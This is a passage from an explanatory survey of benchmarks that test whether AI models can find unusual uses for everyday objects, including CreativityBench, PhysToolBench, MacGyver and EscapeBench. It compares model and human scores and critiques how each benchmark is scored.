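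The first prediction was right. GPT-3.5 averaged 38.7% over all settings, while people scored 85.8%. The second prediction was wrong for the standard prompt, under which GPT-4o scored about 12 to 14 points lower than people at every temperature. But with chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o scored 85.0%, and the difference from people was no longer statistically significant. The same prompt raised GPT-3.5's score by about 9 points, but it was still far below people's.

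These results do not establish that GPT-4o and people performed equally well. The standard error of the difference was about 3 points, so the data are compatible with a true gap of roughly 6 points in either direction. The test also had only 20 items, and a different 20 might have given a different result, a problem covered in the section on analysing scores.

The procedure may also have favoured the people slightly. Each person answered all 20 items in a row and, after a few items with objects such as swimming caps and wigs, could have noticed that the strangest object on the list tends to be the right one. The models could not have used this pattern because they received each item separately, with no memory of the others. A tester could check for this effect by comparing people's scores on their first few and last few items, or avoid it by mixing in items where the familiar-looking object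 is correct.

GPT-3.5's accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose from 0 to 2, whereas GPT-4o's barely changed until it dipped a little at 2. Gjerde and colleagues take this stability as a sign of more robust reasoning. It at least shows that GPT-4o gave the suitable object a large share of the probability on most items, because if it had only slightly preferred that object, it would have chosen it much less often at higher temperatures.

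### Which items the models failed

Scores varied widely between items. Gjerde and colleagues describe three on which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both using chain-of-thought prompting, had almost opposite scores. For carrying water without a glass, the suitable object was the swimming cap and the associated objects were a plate and a fork. GPT-4o chose the cap every time and GPT-3.5 only 10% of the time. For sweeping a floor without a broom, the options included laundry detergent, a bucket and the wig, and GPT-4o scored 100% and GPT-3.5 0%. Each model got the same score again for fastening paper to a wall without Blu Tack, where the suitable object was a box of plasters and the associated objects were rubber bands and a folder. The researchers picked these items because the models differed on them, so they are not typical of the 20.

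Gjerde and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's failures to functional fixedness. The model did repeatedly cite the suitable object's normal purpose, objecting, for example, that plasters are meant for skin. But its comments on the associated objects fit that explanation less well. It suggested turning the bucket upside down to push dirt into a corner, and looping rubber bands around the corners of the paper and stretching them across the wall. These uses are bad but new, so GPT-3.5 could depart from an object's normal function when the object already had some connection with the job. It may have failed less because it couldn't find new uses than because it looked for them mainly among the associated objects, which is closer to the attraction that Yiu and colleagues had in mind.

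On the cucumber item, by contrast, GPT-4o usually made the same mistake as GPT-3.5 and chose the peeler over the ruler. It is odd that GPT-4o could identify an unusual use for a swimming cap but not for a ruler.

The difference may lie in the properties involved. Swimming caps are waterproof, wigs have strands and plasters are sticky. These are plain facts that anyone describing the objects is likely to mention. Whether a ruler will cut through a cucumber is a matter of degree. It depends on how thin the edge is, how hard a person can press and how little the cucumber resists, and descriptions of rulers seldom cover any of this. The peeler is sharp, so a solver who has written down "needs to be sharp" will be led to it. It fails because its blade is shaped to take off thin strips.

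A test should include both kinds of item and report them separately. On a 20-item test, each item is worth 5 points, so a model could fail every item like the cucumber one and still have a respectable average if there were only one or two of them. Similarly, when GPT-4o and people both score about 85%, they may be getting different items wrong.

### Nine options and pictures

*Reasoning about Affordances*, the longer account of this research, includes a second experiment with 296 people. This experiment added two models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two new versions of the test, one with nine options instead of four and one with pictures instead of the objects' names.

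Going from four options to nine lowers the chance level from 25% to 11%, so even a solver who guesses only when stuck should lose some accuracy. Accuracy fell for both people and models, though GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 stayed well above chance. A longer list is more likely to include objects that mislead the solver by association. The writer is also more likely to include a supposedly wrong object that would work, so each of the eight wrong answers needs the same physical check as the ruler in the compass item.

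The pictures had little effect on people or on GPT-4o, but they significantly lowered Claude 3.5's accuracy. This is surprising because a picture shows the shape of the particular teapot, which a solver given only the word has to imagine. However, the model also has to recognise the object in the picture before it can reason about it. If Claude 3.5 mistook a swimming cap for a bag or a bowl, it made a recognition error, and its score would be a poor measure of how well it understands what caps can do.

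To separate these two explanations, researchers can first ask the model what each picture shows, then compare its choices for the objects it named correctly with its choices when it reads the names. If the gap disappears, the model had trouble recognizing the objects. If the gap remains, the model has knowledge about objects that it can use when it reads their names but not when it sees their pictures.

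### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and the models that Yiu and colleagues tested are older still. None of these models' scores can be used to judge what the models of late 2026 can do.

No published study seems to have run either set of items on 2026 models. Anyone who tries will have to deal with contamination, since newer models may well have trained on the items. Gjerde and colleagues put their full materials online, and Yiu and colleagues printed the compass item with its answer in a widely read article. A fair rerun would use the old items alongside new ones written in the same way. If adults found the old and new items equally hard but a model did much better on the old ones, contamination would be the likely reason.

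The closest evidence on more recent models comes from Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AFFORDANCE20Q*. They criticize existing tests, including the one by Gjerde and colleagues, for giving the model each object's name. A model that reads "knife" can answer "cutting" from memory without considering the blade. Their test is instead a game of twenty questions, in which the model sees a list of eight affordances, such as piercing or conducting heat, and has to find out which a hidden object has. It may ask only yes-or-no questions about physical properties such as material and shape, and a second model answers them from a prepared description.

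People won 64.2% of these games. The best of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 45.9%, and GPT-5 won 35.5%. Jiang and colleagues then told the models the object's name in 295 of the games. Their accuracy rose sharply, to between 54.6% and 75.6%.

This shows that names help a great deal, but it is a weaker criticism of object-choice tests than it may appear. Jiang and colleagues mostly ask what an object of that kind can ordinarily do, so a model can answer correctly from memory. In a tool innovation item, remembering that teapots hold tea does not help with drawing a circle. The name still lets the model recall that teapots have round bases, but the test is meant to measure whether a model can recall a property and work out what it is good for.

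Poor questioning may also explain the low scores with hidden names. A model has to ask good questions to win, and Jiang and colleagues found that the models learned almost nothing more after about the fifth question. A model might understand what a rigid, pointed object can do but be poor at finding out that an object is rigid and pointed.

One of their checks would transfer well to object-choice tests. In 30 games, they changed a property of the hidden object, for example by making a blade soft and flexible, so that a different affordance became correct. GPT-5 gave the old answer in 6.7% of these games and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 16.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. These percentages are rough, since each game counts for more than 3 points. A test writer could apply this check to the compass item by adding that the teapot has a square base and putting a round-bottomed vase on the list. A solver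 who still picks the teapot was not relying on the shape of its base.

Other recent benchmarks remove the usual tool but require a different kind of answer. In the hardest part of *PhysToolBench* (2025), no conventional tool is available, and a multimodal model has to build a new one from surrounding objects. *PhysToolBench* tested 32 models across all its levels, which start with recognising a tool, and found that their understanding of tools was significantly deficient.

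Image generators have struggled in a similar way. In their preprint, Yiu and colleagues asked DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model, to draw people solving problems with usual and unusual tools. It was reasonably good at the usual ones but could not fit the unusual ones into the action. Three years later, Li and colleagues found the same pattern in far better systems, including the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. Scores were lower for unusual substitutes than for usual tools, and also lower for tools that could not work. Even when the prompt described the outcome, the systems often produced a more familiar scene instead. Depicting a tool in use is a different skill from choosing an object, however. A system may be unable to draw a coin turning a screw convincingly even if a language model could explain how it is done.

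A test that only involves choosing an object can also give too much credit, by rewarding a choice that the solver could not carry out. Qian and colleagues tested ten recent models and found that they could often select a plausible object but not identify which part of it would solve the problem, or the physical reason why.

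## Asking for the right part and the physical reason

*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) asked several models how to loosen hair and soap blocking the narrow overflow slot of a bathroom sink so that they can be rinsed away. The reference answer is a beard trimmer, specifically its plastic guard comb, whose teeth fit into the slot and can rake out soft material. One model chose the trimmer but proposed using the cutting blades, an answer that would have received full marks on a test that scored only the choice of object.

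Naming the right object is weak evidence of understanding. The solver may have guessed, had the wrong part in mind, like the model with the blades, or had the right part in mind but a false idea of why it works. Asking for the part exposes many of these cases, and asking how the part does the job exposes more. But each extra question needs its own reference answer, and a more specific question usually has more sound answers that the test's makers could overlook.

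### How the researchers built CreativityBench

In CreativityBench, a text-only benchmark from May 2026, Qian and colleagues had already asked for an object, a part and instructions for using it. To make the catalogue of household objects on which the benchmark is based, they had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, list 50 objects for each of eight places, such as the kitchen, the garage and the garden. The model then split each object into at most eight parts and described them.

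These descriptions include physical attributes that stay the same, such as shape, material and rigidity, and states that can change, such as being wet, full or out of reach. A change of state can alter what an object is good for. For example, an empty vacuum cleaner bag can store things, while a full one can serve as a cushion. The catalogue lists such variants separately, so roughly 400 objects became 3,816 entries with 26,238 parts.

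Each part also has a set of affordances, and each affordance has four components:

f = (a, C_u, C_e, C_r)

Here a is the action, and the other three are conditions that must hold for it to work. The table applies the scheme to the teapot from the last section as an illustration.

| Component | Meaning | Example: the teapot's base |
|---|---|---|
| a | The action that the part makes possible | Guiding a pencil round in a circle |
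| C_u, the use condition | What someone must do to the object first | Empty the teapot |
| C_e, the environment condition | What the surroundings must provide | A flat table |
| C_r, the recipient condition | What the thing acted on must be like | Paper that lies flat and is wider than the base |

GPT-5.2 gave each part six affordances: its normal use, labelled 0, and five substitute uses graded from 1 to 5. Level 5 is a use people would readily adopt, and level 1 is a last resort. In an example the researchers wrote for the model, the normal use of a reading-glasses lens is to magnify print. Breaking the lens to cut tape is only level 2 because it is dangerous and ruins the glasses.

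Qian and colleagues then built each task by taking an affordance from the catalogue and having GPT-5.2 invent a problem that it would solve. If they had started with a problem, they would have had to find an object that solved it and hope that there wasn't a better one. The story describing the problem could not reveal the object, the part or the action. For example, if the affordance is making a small spot damp, the story can be about a stain on a jacket, with no spray bottle or wet cloth to hand.

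Something else in the scene might still solve the problem better, so a model compared the chosen part with the alternatives. It first checked the other parts of the same object, and the researchers dropped the affordance if any of them was a strong alternative. The model then checked the parts of other objects, considering how easy each part was to reach, what damage it might do, how willing people would be to use it, and how common and safe the use was. The researchers left out any object with a part that was better than the chosen one or too close to it to rank.

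The remaining objects could serve as distractors, the benchmark's term for wrong options. Some distractors could do the job less well, and others could not do it at all. The finished benchmark has 14,280 tasks, each with 3, 6, 9 or 12 distractors.

A solver receives the story and a description of every part of every object, but not the list of affordances. It has to work out what a round, rigid base is good for, but doesn't have to remember that a teapot has one. The descriptions may also give away a few uses, because the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to note anything else that mattered for affordances. In their example of such a note, the rim of a glasses frame can hook onto thin supports, which is already a use.

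### Scores for the object and the part

The ten models that Qian and colleagues tested chose the right object in 51% of tasks on average, and both the right object and the right part in 19%.

A solver that picks at random from one right object and d distractors succeeds with probability 1/(d + 1). If equal numbers of tasks have 3, 6, 9 and 12 distractors, then

chance level = (1/4 + 1/7 + 1/10 + 1/13) / 4 ≈ 14%

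The objects have about seven parts each, so a random guess gets both the object and the part right about 2% of the time. The models scored well above chance on both measures.

The drop from 51% to 19%, which the researchers treat as a sign of serious weakness, was partly inevitable because the models had to get both the object and the part right. A better measure of their trouble with parts is how often they matched the reference answer's part once they had the right object, which was 37% of the time, against about 15% for guessing. They missed it in the other 63% of cases even though they had a written description of every part.

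| | Right object | Right object and part | Feasibility when both were right | Feasibility when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% | 4.39 | 4.30 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% | 3.26 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% | 3.67 | 3.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% | 3.23 | 2.69 |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 21.5% | 3.48 | 2.16 |
| Average of all ten | 51.5% | 19.1% | 3.59 | 3.08 |

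The last two columns come from another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which rated from 1 to 5 whether a person could carry out the proposed action.

Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, found the right part 25.9% of the time, compared with 18.2% for GPT-5.2. This is surprising, since GPT-5.2 is generally the stronger model and wrote the catalogue and the tasks. But when the models had the right part, the judge rated GPT-5.2's instructions higher, at 3.87 for overall correctness against 2.65 for Qwen3-32B's. Qian and colleagues conclude that discovering an unusual use and reasoning soundly about it are different abilities, and that models differ in which they do better.

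The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The judge rated each model only on the tasks that model got right, so the two models' ratings cover different tasks. The judge also marked whether the instructions covered the use, environment and recipient conditions, although the prompt asked for "detailed instructions" without mentioning these conditions. A model would lose marks just for writing briefly. And the claim that Qwen3-32B is better at discovery assumes that a model has discovered nothing when its answer differs from the reference answer.

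### One reference answer for each task

A person could draw a circle with either the round base of a teapot or the rim of its lid. A test that accepts only the base will mark down anyone who chose the lid. An object-choice test doesn't have this problem, because the answer is "teapot" in either case.

Qian and colleagues explain that they chose a single reference answer so that they could compare models cleanly, and they don't deny that other solutions exist. Their checks removed many rival answers, but the checks identified the best answer rather than every answer that would work, and one criterion was how common the use is. When two parts would both work, this criterion favours the more familiar one, so a solver can lose the point for a sound but more original idea, which is odd in a test of creativity.

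The feasibility ratings give some idea of how often this may happen. When GPT-5.2 chose a different object and a different part from the reference answer, its proposed actions averaged 4.30, almost the same as the 4.39 when it agreed. The judge gave each action 0, 1 or 2 points, which the researchers converted to a scale from 1 to 5. An average of 4.30 therefore means that at least 65% of the actions received the top mark, which is for actions that make sense and would be feasible in practice. Many of the GPT-5.2 answers counted as wrong were probably reasonable, although an action can be feasible without solving the problem, and the judge may have rated well-written plans too highly.

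This matters for the comparison with Qwen3-32B. Let s be the share of a model's answers that match the reference answer, and w the share of its other answers that would also work. Then

true success rate = s + (1 − s) × w

If none of Qwen3-32B's other answers worked, GPT-5.2 would need just over 9% of its own other answers to work to overtake it. If a fifth of Qwen3-32B's other answers worked, GPT-5.2 would need about 28%. The published results don't include the share of each model's other answers that worked, so we can't tell from them which model is better at finding uses that work.

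The researchers had the judge compare the wrong answers with the reference answers, and it preferred the reference answer more than 95% of the time. But they first gave it the benchmark's explanation of why the reference answer was better, and the lowest mark it could give was for a prediction that was "somewhat reasonable" but clearly worse. Many of the wrong answers could therefore still have been workable. The researchers also report that mistaken physics, such as choosing a part with an unsuitable shape or material, was the main cause of failure. This finding has the same weakness, because it comes from a model sorting explanations of why the reference answer was better.

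People did badly on these tasks too. Ten annotators with backgrounds in science or engineering tried 100 of them. They chose the right object 45% of the time, and the right object and part 14.6% of the time, which is slightly below the average model. Adults did far better on the object-choice tests in the last section. Qian and colleagues attribute the low scores to the effort of keeping so many written descriptions in mind, which is plausible, since a scene with 12 distractors has about 90 parts. Or people may often have had a different idea that would have worked. The annotators later rated the reference answers and the arguments for them 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness. Whichever explanation is right, we can't conclude from scores on this benchmark that models lack an ability that people have.

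GPT-5.2's own score raises the same doubt. It wrote the catalogue and the tasks but agreed with only 18% of the reference answers when it tried to solve the problems afresh.

The researchers supervised this work and refined the instructions, but they checked only a 0.1% sample of the output. They report that 95% of the catalogue sample and 98% of the task sample passed human review. If they drew the task sample from the finished tasks, it contained about 14 tasks, too few to establish a 98% pass rate.

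The researchers spread the CreativityBench tasks roughly evenly over the six levels, and level 0 is a part's normal use, so about one task in six tests tool use rather than tool innovation. Level 5 is doubtful too, since it covers uses that people would adopt without much thought. Results at the lower levels above 0 are therefore better evidence of innovation than the overall score.

A tester can avoid most of these difficulties by giving the tasks to people first and accepting every answer that works when somebody tries it. If that is too much work, several judges can rate each answer without knowing which is the reference.

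### Rare uses, distractors and descriptions on request

Models did worse on CreativityBench when the reference answer was a rare use. The researchers measured rarity by the level of the use and by how many similar affordances the catalogue contained. Scores were lower at levels 1 and 2 than at levels 3 to 5. On the second measure, they were lowest for affordances with only a few similar ones in the catalogue.

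This would be expected if models rely on association, but a fair comparison needs matched pairs of uses, which neither measure provides. Level 1 includes awkward or imperfect uses, and the number of similar affordances shows how often a use appears in GPT-5.2's catalogue, not how often people write about it. The people's scores varied less with rarity than the models' did, which is some evidence of a difficulty specific to models, although 100 tasks are not many to divide into groups.

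Accuracy also fell as the number of distractors rose, as it had when Gjerde and colleagues lengthened their lists. More surprisingly, the models did better when all the distractors were similar to the right answer, even though a part that almost works should be more tempting than one that doesn't work at all. Qian and colleagues suggest that similar distractors act as a hint. If several objects in a list are absorbent, for example, the solver may realise that the job calls for something absorbent. Uses that many objects offer, more or less well, may also tend to be common ones, in which case this is partly the effect of rarity again.

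In the standard test, the model receives all the descriptions at once. The researchers also tried a version in which it had to request them one object at a time. When they compared the two versions on a tenth of the tasks, GPT-5.2's score for choosing the right object and part fell from 14.2% to 8.3%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 24.9% to 7.0%, so Qwen3-32B lost its lead.

Both models usually answered after two or three turns, and the researchers conclude that models commit to an early idea without looking further. This fits GPT-5.2, which had requested the right object's description in only 8% of the tasks where it got both the object and the part wrong. (It had done so in only 30% of the tasks it got fully right, so it must often have relied on names and general knowledge.) But Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, took about eight turns and had read the right description in 68% of its complete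 failures, and it scored only 4.7%. Testers using this format should record which descriptions a model requests, because failing to request the trimmer's description is a different problem from reading it and failing to identify a use for the trimmer.

Chain-of-thought prompting made little difference in CreativityBench, with changes ranging from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 4. The standard prompt already included an instruction to reason before answering, so the researchers were comparing free reasoning with reasoning in prescribed steps. They made the same comparison in a small pilot study on the MacGyver problems that the next section describes. Their result shows only that prescribing the steps added little, so it need not conflict with the experiment in which Gjerde and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting to bring GPT-4o level with people.

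### Pictures of ordinary and broken tools

Someone who needs a substitute for a missing tool usually looks around the room rather than reading a list of attributes, so several benchmarks use pictures. In *PhysToolBench* (October 2025), a model sees numbered objects and gives the number of the one to use, or answers "None" if nothing will do. Five experts devised the items, made about 90% of the pictures with an image generator, and photographed real objects for the rest.

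On the hardest level, where the usual tool is missing, GPT-5 scored 46% and o3, another OpenAI model, scored 50%, a difference of seven items out of about 200. Five people scored between 82% and 89%, so they largely agreed with the reference answers. This makes the models' lower scores easier to interpret than those on CreativityBench. But the models only had to identify objects, not parts. Also, the task in one of the hard items is to turn a slotted screw, and the answer is a coin, which is a well-documented substitute.

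Another group of items in *PhysToolBench* better tests whether a model considers physical properties. The picture contains the usual tool, but it is damaged, such as a cracked plunger that can't form a seal. People scored between 90% and 94% on these items, while GPT-5 scored 37% and o3 scored 23%. A model that considered what plungers are for, but not the condition of this one, would fail in this way. GPT-5's score rose to 55% when the researchers had it examine close-ups of the separate objects, so it had probably overlooked some of the damage.

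Prismatic-7B, a small model that answered "None" to nearly everything, had the highest score of any model on the damaged tools, at 56%. It scored 1% on the hardest level. A tester who includes broken tools should pair each one with an intact version of the same item and give credit only when the solver gets both right.

In June 2026, *Beyond APIs* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced PhysTool-Bench, whose name differs from the earlier benchmark's only by a hyphen. The tests are quite different. Each picture in PhysTool-Bench shows about nine tools, including all the usual ones for a job, and the model has to choose the ones the job requires, three on average, and put them in the order of use. The benchmark tests tool use, so a low score is not evidence about innovation. It can still help a tester interpret a failure on an innovation test, because a model that can't pick out the usual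 tools for a job has a more basic problem than finding substitutes.

The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 21.0% of the 2,510 queries exactly right. An answer with one superfluous tool or one mistake in the order gets no credit. When Ma and colleagues allowed superfluous tools, the score rose to 32.1%. A member of their team tried 100 of the queries and got 38% exactly right overall, but 75% in fields that the person knew well. Low human scores can therefore reflect unfamiliar subject matter rather than faulty reference answers. Unfamiliarity would be a less plausible explanation for low human scores on CreativityBench, whose objects come from ordinary homes.

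Ma and colleagues also examined 100 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures. Of the tools that it wrongly left out, 41% were ones that it recognised when asked to list what was in the picture but didn't identify as needed for the job. Another 37% were clearly visible, but the model never recognised them, and 22% were hidden or too small. The researchers conclude that models lack practical knowledge of what tools are for, and that perception is not the main obstacle. But by their own count, the model failed to recognise more than half of the missing tools. The artificial pictures don't seem to have caused the failures, since the score was almost the same on 201 pictures of real scenes.

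### The same catalogue in pictures

The trimmer problem comes from MM-CreativityBench, which Qian and colleagues made from the same catalogue as the text version. They again built the tasks backwards, and used an image generator to produce pictures of each scene, object and part. A model first sees the whole scene. At each turn, it can then ask for a closer look at an object or part, or give its answer. Human annotators checked all 333 tasks and discarded or rewrote any with more than one valid answer, so the reference answers should be more reliable than the text version's.

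The scores were still similar. GPT-5.4 chose the right object 43.5% of the time, and the right object and part 19.2% of the time. The best model without special training, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 24.0% for the object and part, but with only 333 tasks, its lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. The main results do not include scores for people. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so these figures do not show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

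The researchers' records of where the models looked seem to support only half of their claim that models look around enough but make poor use of what they see. When Qwen3-VL-32B chose the wrong object, it had looked at the right one in 75% of cases. But when it failed to find the right part, it had looked at a close-up of that part in only 11% of cases, so it seems to have moved on before examining the object closely enough.

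Some of the reference answers are still open to argument. In one task, a metal towel hook is pressing into a painted wall, and the user wants something small to prevent dents and scratches. The reference answer is the rubber pad on the end of a shower curtain rod. A model that chose a towel got no credit, on the grounds that a towel may bunch up or slip. But a towel folded behind the hook would probably have protected the paint without anyone having to take down the shower rod.

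Different factors also made tasks hard in the two versions of the benchmark. In text, models did better when the distractors were similar to the right answer and when the use was a common one. In pictures, similar distractors often lowered the scores, and common uses did not help. The researchers suggest that in text, similar objects draw attention to the property that matters, while in pictures they cause confusion. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they could account for any result.

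The difference may come from the descriptions. If five of them mention an absorbent surface, the repeated word is a clue, whereas a picture of five sponges and towels doesn't name the property they share. The distractors differ too. For the picture version, the researchers chose similar objects that lacked something essential, and people checked that these objects would fail. The picture version also had far fewer tasks, so its results for any one level of use are much less certain. To find the cause, someone would have to give the same tasks to the same models in both forms. Until then, a test writer can't assume that a rarer use or a near miss will make an item harder.

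### Training a model to find the right part

Qian and colleagues also tried to train the missing ability, starting with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that scored 15.6% on MM-CreativityBench for choosing the right object and part. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate worked examples that GPT-5.4 wrote using the catalogue. Each example examined promising objects and parts one by one and explained whether they would work.

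In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on pairs of responses to the same situation, one well founded and one flawed. GPT-5.4 wrote the flawed responses, following instructions to sound plausible while inventing properties or ignoring what the picture showed. The training method, direct preference optimisation, made the model more likely to produce well-founded responses and less likely to produce flawed ones.

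The first stage alone raised the score to 20.4%, and the second alone to 24.0%. Together they raised it to 41.7%, more than twice GPT-5.4's score. The model also took about 6 turns per task, down from 19. A larger model with 8 billion parameters improved from 19.2% to 39.3%. The untrained models' low scores were therefore not a fixed limit for models of this size.

The training tasks shared no scenes, objects or parts with the test, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers. It may have become better at connecting how a part looks with what it can do. But the catalogue that guided the worked examples also supplied the reference answers, so the model may instead have learned which kinds of solution the catalogue favours, such as a rubber pad rather than a folded towel. That would raise its score on this benchmark without making it better at improvising. Testing the model on another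 team's items would help to tell these explanations apart. The hardest level of *PhysToolBench* would be a good place to start, because people have already been shown to agree with most of its answers.

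## Scoring solutions written in free text

A tester can also describe a problem and let the solver write down what to do. In one such problem, someone has to roll out dough without a rolling pin. They have a full bottle of wine, a silicone spatula, a cotton towel, a two-litre water jug and a cutting board. The list still helps the solver, but the solver has to think of the use and may combine several objects. It can also get credit for a sound idea that the test's makers didn't think of, such as rolling the jug instead of the bottle. The drawback is that answers can't be scored against a single reference answer, so somebody has to judge whether each one would work, usually just by reading it.

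### The MacGyver problems

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,683 problems of this kind, each written by GPT-4 in three rounds. GPT-4 first wrote a plain problem in a setting such as a hotel room or a campsite. It then added a detail that ruled out an earlier solution. In one problem, someone has lost their gloves while building a snowman. Their thick wool socks would make good mittens, but the socks are damp and would make the person's hands colder. In the third round, GPT-4 added objects that were unlikely to help.

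These changes made the problems harder, at least for GPT-4. On a sample of 200, the share of its solutions that were both feasible and efficient fell from 39.1% in the first round to 25.4% in the third.

Three people checked each finished problem. They judged 1,306 to be solvable and 377 to be impossible with the objects given. Of the solvable problems, 1,073 required using an object in a way it wasn't designed for. Only these problems, about 64% of the set, test tool innovation, so a tester should report the score on them separately.

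### How people and models did

Tian and colleagues gave 323 of the problems to 252 people in the UK and to seven models from 2023 or earlier. Solvers could also answer that a problem was impossible and explain why. The table shows the results for people and five of the models. The figures for people and GPT-4 are averages over several answers to each problem, while the other models answered each problem once.

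| | Workable solution | Correctly called impossible | Total correct | Solution partly or mostly wrong | Wrong about whether a solution exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54.9% | 12.9% | 67.8% | 15.3% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | 58.0% | 5.0% | 63.0% | 28.2% | 8.7% |
| Claude 2 | 36.2% | 16.5% | 52.7% | 20.5% | 26.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 35.6% | 5.6% | 41.2% | 41.2% | 17.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 40.6% | 0.0% | 40.6% | 46.3% | 13.1% |
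| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 11.4% | 40.6% | 21.6% | 37.8% |

The researchers concluded that every model had a lower total score than people, but GPT-4 produced workable solutions slightly more often than people did. Its total was lower because it seldom recognised an impossible problem and usually proposed a solution anyway. This is a weakness in judging whether a problem can be solved, not in finding new uses for objects.

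People and GPT-4 also made different kinds of mistakes. People were more likely to give up on a solvable problem. One person, when asked how to get aphids off some flowers, answered that it was tough and they didn't know how. GPT-4 rarely gave up, but it was almost twice as likely as people to write a solution that would fail.

The researchers examined 200 of GPT-4's infeasible solutions. The most common error, at 42.4%, was using a tool in a way that couldn't work, such as stapling duct tape onto broken glasses. Another 17.7% of the errors were steps that missed the point, such as cutting up a quilt to save space in a suitcase. GPT-4 also misjudged space (10.8%), such as by putting a shoebox inside a DVD case, used tools that weren't available (16.9%), and ignored a stated constraint (9.5%). The last two types, about a quarter of the errors, are failures to stick to the problem as written,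 which a model could make even if it understood the objects perfectly.

Subject knowledge also mattered. People did better on household problems, and GPT-4 did better on gardening, farming and fishing. For the aphid problem, GPT-4 suggested soaking crushed garlic in water, a traditional garden remedy. The answer is good, but it is better evidence that GPT-4's training data covered gardening than that GPT-4 can innovate.

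The researchers also counted how often at least one of about four answers to a problem was correct. The figure was 98.8% for people and 92.3% for GPT-4. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, the expected figures would be

people: 1 − (1 − 0.678)⁴ ≈ 98.9%

GPT-4: 1 − (1 − 0.630)⁴ ≈ 98.1%

The people's result almost exactly matches this prediction, while GPT-4's is well below it. Different people tended to fail different problems, but GPT-4's low result suggests that it tended to fail the same ones each time, even though the researchers varied its instructions to reduce repetition.

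### Deciding whether an answer would work

Three raters judged each answer. A solution counted as feasible if it would solve the problem and every step was possible with the objects listed. A feasible solution also counted as efficient if it had no unnecessary steps and a shorter solution was unlikely.

The researchers measured how well raters agreed with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

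where p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters agree on 85% of answers and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.7. The average for the MacGyver answers was 0.71, which is fairly high.

Most of the disagreements were about efficiency. A rater who hasn't thought of the best solution may call a clumsy one efficient, so Tian and colleagues used the lowest of the three ratings for solutions to solvable problems.

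Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, because nobody tried out the solutions. For example, if they all believed that a ruler can't cut a cucumber, they would agree perfectly and mark down a workable solution.

Software can't yet replace human judgement by comparing an answer with a reference solution. Two standard measures of text similarity correlated only weakly with the human ratings (0.07 and 0.12). Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, instead had several language models discuss whether each MacGyver answer was feasible, safe and effective. They report that this method was about as accurate as an individual human rater. It makes large tests affordable, but its accuracy is limited by the quality of the human judgements used to check it.

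Tan and colleagues score the variety of a model's ideas separately. They sample ten possible next steps, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate

H = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c. If all ten steps express one idea, H is 0. If they form four equally likely groups, H is about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). A model with four hopeless ideas would also score 1.39, so H measures variety and not success. Larger and newer models did not reliably score higher on it.

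### Finding a use during a long game

In the MacGyver problems, the solver knows the goal from the start. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024), which came before CreativityBench, requires the solver to work out what needs doing as well. It consists of text versions of room escape games in 36 settings. A player can move between scenes, click on things, apply a tool to an object, combine two tools, or type in text such as a code. In one game, the player lubricates a rusty zip with soap. In another, the player grinds chalk with a pestle, uses the powder to reveal a fingerprint on a mirror, and lifts the print with tape.

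A player who makes no progress for 50 actions in a row gets a hint, so everyone finishes eventually. The main scores are the number of hints and actions used.

| | Hints per game | Actions per game | Progress before the first hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 258 | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 | 690 | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 724 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.5 | 982 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 1,543 | 10% |
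| GPT-4o with added modules | 5.0 | 453 | 47% |

The shortest route through a game takes about 108 actions on average.

The last row gives GPT-4o's results with two extra modules. One kept a list of unsolved tasks and failed attempts, and the other prompted the model to reason about possible uses whenever it found a new tool or task. On the games of normal difficulty, the list alone cut the number of hints GPT-4o used from 9.8 to 6.8, and the other module alone cut it to 7.2. The list doesn't supply new uses for tools, so much of GPT-4o's original trouble was probably in keeping track of a long game with a memory of only ten steps. All the models sometimes repeated an action that had just failed.

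Some of the hints don't concern tools. One puzzle requires the player to work out an eight-digit code from a number plate and a magazine. A tester interested in tool innovation should count hints for applying and combining tools separately from hints for codes.

These games also accept only the solution that their designers had in mind. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) adapted the game software to accept several solutions. Its ten scenarios contain 56 solutions, four for each stage. In one scenario, the player must deal with a beehive and can calm the bees with smoke from a burning newspaper or call an expert whose number is on a flyer. Each player gets four attempts at a scenario, and once a solution has worked, it is blocked.

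People found 79.9% of the solutions on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 53.6% and GPT-5.4 found 48.2%. When one approach failed, the models often switched tools but kept using the same principle. These results are more recent than the EscapeBench scores, and the scoring is fairer to unexpected ideas. But the total also includes solutions such as calling an expert, which is not tool innovation.

### Listing unusual uses for a brick

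In the alternate uses task, which psychologists have used since about 1960, a person lists unusual uses for a common object such as a brick. Scorers may count the ideas (fluency) and the kinds of idea (flexibility), and rate how rare (originality) and how detailed (elaboration) the ideas are. Fluency and elaboration are weak measures of a model's creativity, because a model can write a hundred long answers on request.

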